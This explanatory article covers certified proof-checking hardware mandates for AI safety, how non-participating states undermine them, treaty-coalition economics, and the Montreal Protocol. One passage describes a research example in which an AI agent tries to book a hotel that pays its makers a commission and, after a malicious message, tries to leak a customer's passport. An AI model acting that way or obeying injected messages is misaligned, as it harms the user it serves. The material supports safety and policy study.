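# Non-Participating States and Certified-Hardware Mandates for AI Safety

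## What a proof-checking hardware mandate is and how foreign supply can undo it

A proof-checking hardware mandate is a proposed law under which powerful machines, such as AI chips, DNA printers and drones, would carry out an action only after checking a formal proof that it meets a stated safety rule. A formal proof is a mathematical argument in steps so small that a short computer program can check every one. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for such a law in 2023 as a defence against both AI systems that outthink people and people who would misuse those systems.

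A proof-checking hardware mandate binds only where a government enforces it. An adopting state requires certified hardware, meaning devices that an authority has confirmed contain the checker. It can police its own laboratories and data centres, but it cannot order a foreign factory to build the checker in. If other states go on making, selling or hosting machines without it, people can buy those machines, travel to them or log in to them from home, and the adopting state gets only part of the intended protection. How much it gets is an open question that the mathematics of proof does not settle.

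### Proof-carrying code

The checking scheme predates the worry about AI. In the 1990s, Necula and Lee, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the computer, could safely run code from strangers. In their scheme, described in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to add a program sends with it a formal proof that it obeys the policy.

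Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* then extended the method to any host and any untrusted supplier. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof once. The host checks the proof with a simple validator and can then run the program as often as it likes without further safety checks. The host has to trust the validator and the soundness of its own policy, but it doesn't need a signature or have to trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either the validator rejects the result or the altered program is still safe.

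The host in this scheme checks proofs to protect itself, so an owner who removed the validator from the kernel would expose their own computer. Under a mandate, the device's owner may be the very person the check is meant to stop, and that owner would prefer a machine without it, which is the source of most of the trouble with foreign supply.

### From software to machines

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the method to physical devices. People, with help from AI, write a safety rule in a formal language. An AI system that proposes a program or an action must supply a proof that the proposal satisfies the rule. A small checker inside secure hardware verifies the proof, and the device acts only if the proof passes.

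The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check, even when finding them takes an enormous search. Metamath, a public system for formal mathematics, has a verifier only 300 lines long. Because the proof can be checked, nobody needs to understand or trust the AI that wrote it. The AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. An attacker might target the hardware instead, so Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys.

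They call secure hardware that controls an action in this way a provable contract. Their examples include a plane that will not fly into buildings and a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI systems) that will run only proof-carrying code. Meta-contracts control how people may create or change other contracts. A meta-contract might set a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law. The second option may not be harmless, because local law differs from one country to the next and a checker enforces whatever rule its makers put in.

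*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a software version. It confines an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, to a sealed environment called the Airlock. Every request the agent sends outside must carry a proof that it keeps the terms of a contract. In the paper's travel-booking example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's makers a commission but has no qualifying rating. Later, after reading a malicious message, it tries to send the customer's passport to a stranger. Both requests fail because they break the contract, so the agent can't prove that they keep it. The Airlock doesn't need to work out the agent's motives. The paper proves that the contract's terms hold for every agent, including hostile ones. But the guarantee covers only agents inside the Airlock, and it depends on their having no other channel to the world, such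 as a country full of unguarded machines.

Supplying the proofs looks like the easier half of getting the rest of the scheme to work. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI tools' success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. When the tools had to write the code as well, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages used for verified software. AI provers have become much stronger since then.

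Writing the rule is harder. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a piece of DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered this sort of objection in the comments under a 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by proposing a weaker check. A synthesizer could simply check for a cryptographic signature from a governing body that has declared the sequence safe. This looks buildable, but it replaces a biological fact with an authority's judgment, and a state that does not recognise the authority can appoint its own, or none.

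### One attack and its gates

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the proposal with a bioterrorism plot taken from a survey of catastrophic AI risks. A terrorist group uses an advanced AI to design a deadly virus and plan its manufacture. The group hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and assemble the virus, uses AI-controlled drones to spread it over a crowded area, and then promotes its message with social media bots.

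If provable contracts are everywhere, each stage of the plot requires passing a check. The design software produces a design only with a proof that it is safe for humans. Data centre GPUs run only AI programs that have a safety certificate, and chip plants sell only GPUs that have the checker. The DNA synthesizer needs a proof before it operates, the drone needs one before it flies, and the bots need proof of humanness before they post.

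This is appealing because it provides redundancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the five gates before the bots (design software, GPUs, chip plants, synthesizers, drones) each had a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 attempts. A state outside the scheme breaks that independence. It may have unguarded GPUs, synthesizers and drones, so a group that sets up there gets past several gates in one move.

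Tegmark and Omohundro assume that the scheme applies everywhere. They propose a "global industry standard" for compliant hardware and a mandate on "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware". They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which a company must satisfy before it can market a drug. The comparison is less helpful than it seems because the FDA only has to govern the American market. A bad drug sold only in other countries harms patients in those countries, while a virus made abroad spreads across borders.

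*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) does not discuss a state that refuses the mandate. It argues that malicious users could not turn an openly published AI model to forbidden ends, because of the limits in the hardware it "must run on". But nothing forces the model onto that hardware if somebody sells another kind. The paper itself complains that people with bad intentions can today run open models on whatever machines they can get. If only some states adopted the mandate, this would still be true in the others. Omohundro has since written that his preferred end state needs all AIs under a single proven infrastructure, though he also thinks that people could safely use proofs from AIs in untrusted countries. *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the 2023 paper, gives the strategy something like a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require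 it, but finds it hard to see how the world would get there.

### Five routes of leakage

The word "leakage" comes from climate policy. IPBES's *leakage effect* entry uses a definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which an increase in emissions outside a jurisdiction offsets part of a cut inside it. According to an IPCC glossary, this can happen when energy-hungry production moves to countries without limits, or when weaker demand in countries with limits lowers the world price of oil and gas, so that others burn more. More generally, jurisdictional leakage is the loss of a rule's effect because goods, activity or harm pass through places where the rule does not apply. Proof-checking devices could leak by five routes.

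1. Uncertified imports, where a device without the checker enters the adopting state. A university laboratory orders a DNA synthesizer from a foreign maker, and the machine that arrives prints any sequence.
2. Diversion, where a controlled good moves from its approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. A chip plant with a licence for an advanced manufacturing tool resells it to a plant that makes GPUs without the checker.
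3. Relocation, where the activity itself moves abroad, either bodily or by remote access (the use of computers in another country over a network). A company whose program would fail the check at home rents unguarded GPUs overseas and sends the program down a cable.
4. Cross-border harm, where the dangerous act starts abroad and only its effects arrive. A drone with no checker takes off on the far side of a frontier and flies across.
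5. A rival standard, where another state certifies devices too, but against a weaker rule. A drone carries a genuine foreign certificate, which covers collisions with other aircraft and ignores what the drone drops.

Customs officers can look for smuggled synthesizers and resold tools, but remote access involves no shipment to inspect, and a drone pilot across the border may never have been subject to the adopting state's law. A rival standard poses a different problem, because a proof can be valid even when the specification it proves is harmful. A commenter on the *Provably Safe AI* review asked how anyone would stop a person from running the same process on the specification "this plane will fly into any building I tell it to".

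Much of this applies to any AI rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harms that cross borders, firms that relocate to avoid strict rules, and incompatible national standards among the general difficulties of governing AI. Hardware differs in that it has to be manufactured, and the number of manufacturers varies greatly between devices. The chip agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would cover every state that produces the latest AI chips, so its members could insist on built-in safeguards. A mandate that held for GPUs could still fail for DNA synthesizers. Omohundro noted in 2024 that many suppliers sell them for a few thousand dollars, with no control over what they print.

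### Three kinds of non-participation

A state that never joins breaks no promise, and its position is known, so members can bargain with it or name it in their trade rules. A member that makes its own chips can also end up outside the mandate later by going back to chips without the safeguard, although *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that this would happen gradually enough for others to react.

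A state may also join but not enforce the mandate, either because its government never meant to or because it lacks the inspectors and engineers. This is probably harder to deal with than open refusal, since the state's certificates look as valid as any other member's and the other members have agreed to honour them. The standard example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol. The case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) conclude that this gap let members break the rules.

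Alternatively, a firm may evade the mandate in a state that enforces it. If the government finds out, it can respond using its police, courts and customs records.

The remedy for one situation does not fix the others. A trade ban on outsiders does nothing about a member that fails to carry out inspections, and inspections agreed among members do not cover outsiders. A smuggling ring can flourish even in a country whose government fully complies with the agreement.

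### What older rules can tell

No proof-checking mandate is in force, so evidence on leakage has to come from rules about other things, such as refrigerants, oil tankers, diamonds and machine tools. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that such comparisons can be useful without being close. They give people words for a strategic problem and provide warnings. If a policy worked for uranium but would not work for AI, learning why is also useful.

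Hardware also fits these older cases better than AI as a whole does. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power for large AI projects is physical, detectable and possible to withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Somebody has to build, sell and ship a GPU, much as somebody had to fill and ship a cylinder of refrigerant. Old stock is a problem in both cases too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that chips that lock themselves to an agreed rule give assurance only after somebody has located the chip plants and perhaps the older computing clusters.

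The analogy still has weaknesses. Critics whom Hatz cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect, changes quickly and unpredictably, and is developed in large part by private companies. Remote access adds a difficulty that most of the older goods, such as diamonds, did not pose, because people can use smuggled hardware over a network.

The value of partial compliance also depends on the type of harm. With a pollutant, 95% compliance brings very roughly 95% of the benefit, so leakage is only a partial offset. With a pathogen, one unguarded synthesizer might be enough to cause the harm the mandate is meant to prevent. A mandate that covered 95% of the world's synthesizers could therefore deliver almost none of the hoped-for safety, or nearly all of it if the few people who would misuse a synthesizer cannot get access to the other 5%.

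## Why states stay out of agreements and when enough members bring in the rest

A government can want every other country to require certified hardware and still prefer not to require it at home. If most of the world's DNA synthesizers block dangerous sequences, a country that never adopted the rule is also less likely to suffer an engineered epidemic, and its laboratories keep their cheaper machines. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without bearing its cost.

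A government can stop free-riding inside its own country with a tax or a law. No such authority exists above states, and a treaty binds only those that consent to it. The economist William Nordhaus bases his climate policy proposal in *Climate Clubs* (2015) on the premise that all international agreements are essentially voluntary. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving.

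### Why the coalition stops at four

The standard theory of such treaties comes from another economist, Scott Barrett. His paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concluded that when many countries share a resource, these treaties can do little to improve on having no agreement. His later book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), similarly finds that a few real treaties succeed but most change what states do very little.

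In a simple version of the model, N = 100 identical states each choose whether to adopt a mandate. Adopting costs a state c = 3.5 and gives every state, including the adopter, a benefit of b = 1. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so it doesn't adopt. If all 100 adopt, each gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. Both results follow from b < c < Nb.

Now suppose some states form a coalition whose members adopt whenever doing so benefits them as a group. Each adoption costs the adopter 3.5 and gives every state a benefit of 1, so the coalition adopts only if it has at least four members. With four, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop adopting and it would get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth member would leave, because it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by staying but 4 by leaving, since the other four would still adopt.

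The stable coalition is the smallest group of states that are better off if they all adopt than if none of them do. Its size depends only on c/b, not on the number of states in the world. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) set c/b at 2.5 and get a coalition of three. Nordhaus uses a different cost curve and gets two or three. In the worked example, four adopters out of 100 states produce 4% of the gain from full adoption, and each of the 96 outsiders has a net gain eight times that of a member.

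Only the threat to stop adopting holds the four together. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, points out that a coalition that punishes a member for leaving this way also harms itself.

### Adding a trade penalty

Members can change the sum with a non-party trade restriction, a rule that they may not trade specified goods with states outside the agreement. Suppose the restriction costs an outsider t = 0.1 for each member, and that joining commits a state to adopt. A state that sees k others already in can compare its two options:

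- Inside, it gets (k + 1)b − c.
- Outside, it gets kb − kt.

The state's payoff from joining minus its payoff from staying out is kt − (c − b). Staying out gains the state c − b = 2.5, and each member's restriction reduces that gain by t = 0.1. The state does better by joining once k, the number of members, is greater than the participation threshold of (c − b)/t = 2.5/0.1 = 25.

Below the threshold, members leave until none remain. With 20 members, each has 19 partners, so a state gains 2.5 by leaving and loses only 1.9, and each departure reduces what the next state loses by leaving. Above the threshold, each new member increases what the remaining states lose by staying out, so states join until all 100 are members. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, no membership and full membership, and which one occurs depends on whether enough states act together.

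So far the restriction has cost the members nothing, which is generous. A ban on trade usually hurts both sides, and outsiders may retaliate. Suppose each member also loses 0.1 for every outsider. A state that joins k others faces 99 − k outsiders, so its payoff inside drops to (k + 1)b − c − (99 − k)t. Joining now pays when

kt − (99 − k)t > c − b, or 2k − 99 > 25, or k > 62.

A new member regains its trade with the members but loses trade with everyone still outside. More than half of the other states have to be in before it breaks even on trade, and it must also recover the 2.5. Barrett and Dannenberg derive general forms of both thresholds.

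| Other states already in | Gain from joining, no penalty | Gain if the penalty costs members nothing | Gain if members lose as much as outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −10.4 |
| 25 | −2.5 | 0 | −7.4 |
| 40 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −4.4 |
| 62 | −2.5 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 99 | −2.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The thresholds also assume that members carry out the threat. With 30 states in and 70 out, each member loses 7 from the restriction, twice the cost of adoption, and could end that loss by quietly trading again. An outsider that foresees this has little reason to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observes that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe. He gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, whose members could bar a violator from trading emission permits. Shutting out a large seller would have raised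 the price for every country that bought permits, so those countries might well have refused.

A threat is much easier to believe when members would want to carry it out anyway. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties succeeded partly because it also stopped leakage, which gave members their own reason to enforce it. Coastal states likewise had their own reasons to turn away tankers that broke pollution rules. By this reasoning, a ban on importing uncertified synthesizers is a credible threat, because an adopting state doesn't want those machines in its laboratories. A threat to stop buying an outsider's cars is less credible, because it would hurt the adopting state's own drivers without making anyone safer in the meantime.

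### Getting past the threshold

If joining is worthwhile only once 62 others are in, the first 62 need some assurance that they won't be left alone. A minimum-participation clause provides it by keeping the treaty from taking effect until a stated number of states have ratified it. Until then, nobody has to adopt the mandate or restrict trade, so a state loses nothing by signing early. In the second version of the example, the clause could require 64 ratifications. Each member would then have 63 others beside it, enough to make staying worthwhile, and every outsider would want to join.

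Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on students in Germany, who played in groups of five for small sums. Each group could keep trade separate from a public good or link the two, so that players who didn't contribute lost trade. In one set of games, linking paid only if about four of the five contributed. When any single player could impose the link, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half managed to coordinate. When linking needed four votes and bound everyone who voted for it, three quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. The four-vote rule made groups less likely to attempt the link but much better at making it work. Students aren't governments, but the result suggests that the threshold is a practical problem as well as a mathematical one.

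An entry-into-force clause has much less effect on states' behaviour without a penalty to back it. Suppose a treaty needed all 100 states to ratify, and 99 signed but one refused. The 99 would each have to give up 95.5 to honour the clause. They would rewrite it instead, and the holdout knows this, so the clause does not make every state's choice decisive, as it would in theory. Kyoto had an entry-into-force condition, which in Barrett's view did little to change behaviour. The European Community similarly offered in 1992 to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries adopted the same one. They declined, and the Community dropped the tax.

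Side payments are the other way to bring in reluctant states. In the basic model, a fifth adopter gives the four existing members a total benefit of 4 and needs only 2.5 to be as well off as it would be outside, so the four could pay it and still gain. Deciding who pays is difficult because the recruit ends up with 4 and each founder with less than 1, so every state would rather wait to be recruited. Nordhaus adds that bargaining over money can break up a coalition. If three regions share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two regions can do the same to any new split.

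Payments look more promising for starting an agreement that penalties will later sustain. With the penalty that costs members nothing, the fifth state to join would need a payment of 2.1 and the fifteenth 1.1. The twenty-seventh would need none, and by then the earlier recruits would also have their own reason to stay. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* uses a different model and similarly finds that the best policy is to reward states while cooperation is low and switch to punishment once cooperation reaches a set level. It also warns that punishment is very hard to implement in international agreements.

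### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus used real economic data in this kind of model. Members of a climate club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each country can reach through a tax or a permit market. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused much pollution. The model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India, each with its own output, emissions, costs of cutting emissions, climate damage and trade. A region joins if doing so raises its national income. An algorithm repeatedly changes the membership at random until it finds no group of regions that would gain by joining or leaving.

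The study tested 44 combinations of carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide) and tariffs (from 0% to 10%). With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At the two lowest prices, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 6% tariff brought in all but two regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

A small tariff can reverse the American incentive to stay out. If there is no tariff, the carbon price is $25, and the other high-income countries are members, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. Adding a 4% tariff makes it $44.1 billion a year better off inside.

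The club failed at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because most regions accepted the tariff and stayed out. A hardware rule with a very strict proof requirement could likewise keep states out and leave more unguarded machines in the world than a looser rule would.

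Small tariffs work so well in the model because they benefit the countries that impose them. A big importer can use a tariff to push down the price that foreign sellers receive. This result depends on outsiders not retaliating with their own tariffs, and Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible either. If outsiders do retaliate, the threshold of 62 seems to fit better than the threshold of 25.

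### The EU's carbon border charge

Nobody has built a full climate club, but the European Union has part of one. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism applies the EU's internal carbon price to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. This is meant to prevent carbon leakage, for example when buyers switch to foreign steel because only European steelmakers pay for their emissions. The EU has long protected its factories by giving them free emission permits, which it is now phasing out. It created the border charge to replace those permits, and the charge has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*).

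On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the EU's carbon border levy. The charge would extend in January 2028 to 417 "downstream goods", which contain a lot of iron, steel or aluminium and have had only minor processing (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The agreement still needs formal adoption. Without the extension, a foreign firm could avoid the charge by turning its steel into simple parts and shipping those instead. A hardware mandate would have the same gap if it covered GPUs but not the servers that contain them.

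The agreement also sets out a process for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market. This is a sensible precaution, but it also gives exporters reason to hope that the charge will lapse when it starts to hurt Europeans.

The border charge only partly tests the theory. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the charge's purpose as preventing leakage and promoting decarbonisation worldwide, whereas a climate club's tariff is mainly meant to bring in members. Nordhaus had expected such charges to do little for participation because they apply only to the carbon in traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on imported power would barely affect its coal plants. In the model, t would be too small to bring in members.

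The charge imposes costs on outsiders. Das, in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (2026), describes small Indian firms, especially steel exporters, facing added costs and weaker European demand. *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a chapter of the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, calls the charge one of the EU's most persistently divisive policies. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that Europe imposed it unilaterally, and the dispute resurfaced at the COP30 climate summit in Brazil. The same chapter notes that countries able to make low-carbon goods may gain an advantage in the European market. The charge has been in full operation for less than a year, which is too short to judge whether it will lead other governments to adopt their own carbon prices.

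### Objections to the model

States that differ from one another also stay out. Nordhaus's 15 regions vary in size, wealth and pollution, and without a tariff they still don't join. When the simulation started from Kyoto's original members with no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. Differences between states matter more for which ones hold out. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, in 45%. For a hardware mandate this could be decisive, even if fourteen of the fifteen regions join, when the one that stays out is where the factories are.

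The model also has states choose only once, whereas real states meet year after year and can punish each other later. The second model in Barrett (1994) repeats the game forever, but rules out punishments that the members would agree to abandon when the time came. There was again little improvement when many countries were involved. The worked example suggests why. If 99 adopters suspended their mandates to punish one deserter, each would give up 95.5 for as long as the punishment lasted, so they would be strongly tempted to forgive.

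The objection that Nordhaus leaves out domestic politics is harder to answer, because governments have often behaved in partisan, ideological and short-sighted ways. One Canadian government ratified Kyoto but did not adopt the policies needed to comply, and the next gave up on the target. One reply is to treat b, c and t as costs and benefits to the government in power. The same arithmetic then applies, but an election can change the values.

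Politics can also strengthen a penalty. Barrett recounts how the United States broke trade rules with steel tariffs in 2002. The EU prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin.

A further weakness is the assumption that every adopter adds the same benefit. If one unguarded synthesizer is enough for a catastrophe, the first 99 adopters might achieve little and the last one a great deal. Free-riding would then be less tempting near the end, since the last state would be deciding whether it got any protection at all, but early joiners would have less to gain by joining. These incentives also depend on states knowing where the threshold for catastrophe is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals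 and the prevention of dangerous climate change* argues that a clearly identified red line would spur countries to act together. Experiments suggest, however, that uncertainty about its location may have to fall to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value. Nobody can estimate how many unguarded synthesizers would be too many with anything like that precision.

### The three numbers for a hardware mandate

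For certified hardware, c would include the cost of designing and certifying the checker, paying inspectors, and using machines that are slower or block some legitimate jobs. For a leading AI or military power, it would also include any advantage it gave up to rivals, which might be by far the largest part. Some of c falls as more states adopt, because a company that rents out guarded GPUs then loses fewer customers to unguarded ones abroad. Like a trade penalty, this makes adopting more attractive as more states do it.

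The benefit b is the reduction in each state's risk when one more state adopts, and it varies widely by device. A check on synthesizers protects people far away, because epidemics spread across borders. A check on small drones mainly protects the country where they fly, and perhaps its neighbours. A state has reason to adopt without a treaty if its own benefit exceeds its cost, so free-riding should be a smaller obstacle for drones than for synthesizers.

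The penalty t is what an outsider loses for each adopting state that refuses to buy its devices, sell it chips and manufacturing tools, or let its firms use data centres. It would vary between members, since a state that makes a component nobody else can make could matter more than fifty states that only buy finished machines. For advanced AI chips, the outcome may depend on two rival powers, in which case a two-player model of defection would fit better than one with 100 equal states.

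An outsider can also reduce t by building its own supply. If it cut its loss in the first version of the example from 0.1 to 0.02 per member, the threshold would rise from 25 members to 125, so it would stay out even if all 99 other states joined.

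## The Montreal Protocol: trade bans on non-parties and the illegal CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to end the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the band of gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. The treaty restricted trade with states that had not joined from the start, and every state eventually joined. Years later, factories inside a member state secretly made large amounts of a banned CFC.

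### A treaty with a trade ban built in

Under *Article 16* of the Protocol, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional bodies had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. By that date, 29 countries and the European Community had ratified it, and together they accounted for more than four-fifths of consumption.

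The consumption test probably mattered more than the number of states, because an outsider refused by eleven small importers can sell elsewhere, while one refused by the buyers of two-thirds of the world's CFCs has lost most of its market. The clause therefore worked as a participation threshold measured in trade.

Article 4 contains the trade restrictions. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, as later amended, covers the original group of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) as follows:

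| What crosses the border | Rule for members | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled chemicals from a non-party | Ban imports | 1 January 1990 |
| Controlled chemicals to a non-party | Ban exports | 1 January 1993 |
| Goods from a non-party that contain the chemicals | Ban imports of listed goods | List due by 1 January 1992, ban within a year of its taking effect |
| Goods from a non-party made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decide whether a ban is feasible | 1 January 1994 |
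| Technology for making or using the chemicals | Discourage exports to non-parties and give them no new subsidies | No date set |

The export ban in the 1987 version of Article 4 applied only to developing-country members. Rich members could still sell CFCs to non-members, but from 1993 those sales counted against their consumption limits. An amendment later extended the ban to all members.

The list of goods containing the chemicals included refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols, fire extinguishers and insulation boards. A customs officer can test these for CFCs. Electronics were harder to check because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent that evaporated before the boards reached a port. In November 1993 the members considered a ban on such goods and called it "not feasible" at that stage in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*. They asked their technical panel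 to keep the question under review.

Hardware rules would run into the same limit. An adopting state could block imports of unguarded GPUs and, with more effort, of servers that contain them. But an AI model trained on unguarded GPUs is a file, and it may contain nothing that shows which chips were used to train it.

Under Article 4, a state's treatment depends on what it does as well as whether it has signed. Members may trade with a non-party if it has submitted data showing its compliance and a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls. A state that has joined the Protocol but rejected the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. Each time members added a chemical, they could therefore threaten a new trade ban on any state that refused the controls on it. A hardware agreement would need a similar rule, because its safety specification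 would have to change as devices became more powerful. Without one, a state that still certified GPUs against the first version might pass as a full member for decades.

Taiwan shows why the compliance route is useful. It can't join UN treaties, but it followed the Protocol's controls anyway, largely to protect its exporters. Any agreement on AI chips would have to deal with Taiwan too, because its factories make most of the advanced ones.

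### Time and money for developing countries

Developing countries had a fair complaint about the treaty. Rich countries had used nearly all the CFCs until then, and refrigerators were only beginning to reach ordinary households in China and India. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to meet each control. Members later agreed to end CFC production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

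The extra time did not persuade China or India to join at first. They wanted money and access to the substitutes. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional cost to developing countries of giving up the chemicals. For example, the Fund can pay for the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to use another coolant. The members budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

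The Fund is a side payment, and the members avoided much of the usual quarrel over who pays by splitting the cost according to the scale the UN already used for its own budget.

In November 2026 the members agreed on a Fund budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. China, one of the countries recruited to the treaty, has phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances since 1991, more than half of the total for all developing countries, according to a Chinese vice minister quoted in Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026).

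### Why the holdouts joined

The trade ban probably persuaded some countries to join, though it may not explain every case. South Korea exported refrigerators, air-conditioned cars and electronics to countries that had already joined. It stood to lose those markets, and it joined in 1992. As Barrett points out, the ban also protected members from leakage, which helps explain why outsiders believed the threat.

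The ban had less force against China and India. Both could make their own CFCs, so an embargo on the chemicals would have done them little harm. Neither yet depended on selling refrigerators abroad, so the ban mainly threatened exports they hoped to have later. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy Article 4, because big states with their own factories are the ones a treaty most needs to recruit.

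Money fits the timing better than the trade threat does. Both governments asked for it, refused to join without it, and joined soon after they got it. But the effects of the two are hard to separate because the threat and the offer grew over the same period. The import ban on CFCs began only six months before the London meeting, and members adopted the list of banned products in 1991. The sums were also small for countries of that size. The principle that rich members would keep paying the additional costs, however long the phase-out took, probably mattered more than the amount.

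Cheap substitutes and the interests of producers explain why rich countries wanted a strict treaty at all. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It expected regulation at home, and it could sell patented replacements at higher prices if a treaty also stopped its competitors from selling CFCs. American officials had estimated that the benefits to the United States from fewer skin cancers would be many times its costs even if no other country cut CFCs, so it had no reason to free-ride.

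The same commercial interest made India reluctant to join. Its government feared that a few foreign firms would own the substitutes and charge whatever they liked, and the promises of money and technology were partly a response to that fear. The explanations are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Self-interest and substitutes produced a core of rich members, the trade ban drew in exporters, and the Fund brought in India and China. Their separate contributions can't be measured, because there is no comparison case in which one of them was absent.

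A chipmaker with a good proof checker might support a hardware mandate, as DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, if it saw a chance to shut out cheaper rivals. But no government thought CFCs would decide a war. Giving them up meant retooling some factories, and a few hundred million dollars could persuade a government to do that. A state that sees unguarded GPUs as a military necessity would need a far larger payment, or something other than money, to give them up.

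### Smuggling during the grace period

By 2009 every UN member had ratified the Protocol, so the trade ban on non-parties no longer applied to any of them. Long before then, differences in the deadlines for ending CFC production had created a black market. From 1996 rich countries could no longer make CFCs for ordinary use, but developing countries could until 2010, and Russia kept producing them after its deadline. Millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and a steep federal tax made the remaining legal supply expensive.

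Smugglers met the demand. A common estimate is that they traded 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide in the mid-1990s, around a tenth of legal production, but the estimates are rough and some are nearly twice as high. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs were still legal to import and chemists can't easily tell clean recycled gas from new.

In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for imports and exports. They also added *Article 4A* (Ozone Secretariat), under which a member that is still making a chemical for its own market after its deadline must stop exporting used, recycled and reclaimed stocks of it, except for destruction. Exporters in that country can therefore no longer justify a shipment by claiming that the gas is used, a claim most likely to be false where new gas is still being made.

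A hardware agreement that gave poorer states ten more years with uncertified synthesizers would create a similar price gap, and dealers would have the same reason to sell new machines as second-hand ones.

### An unexpected rise in CFC-11

CFC-11 boils near room temperature, which makes it useful for blowing bubbles into insulating foam. Old foam leaks the gas for decades. The leftover stock, which specialists call the bank, held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. Members had reported almost no production since 2006, and the ban became worldwide in 2010, so emissions should have shrunk each year as the bank emptied.

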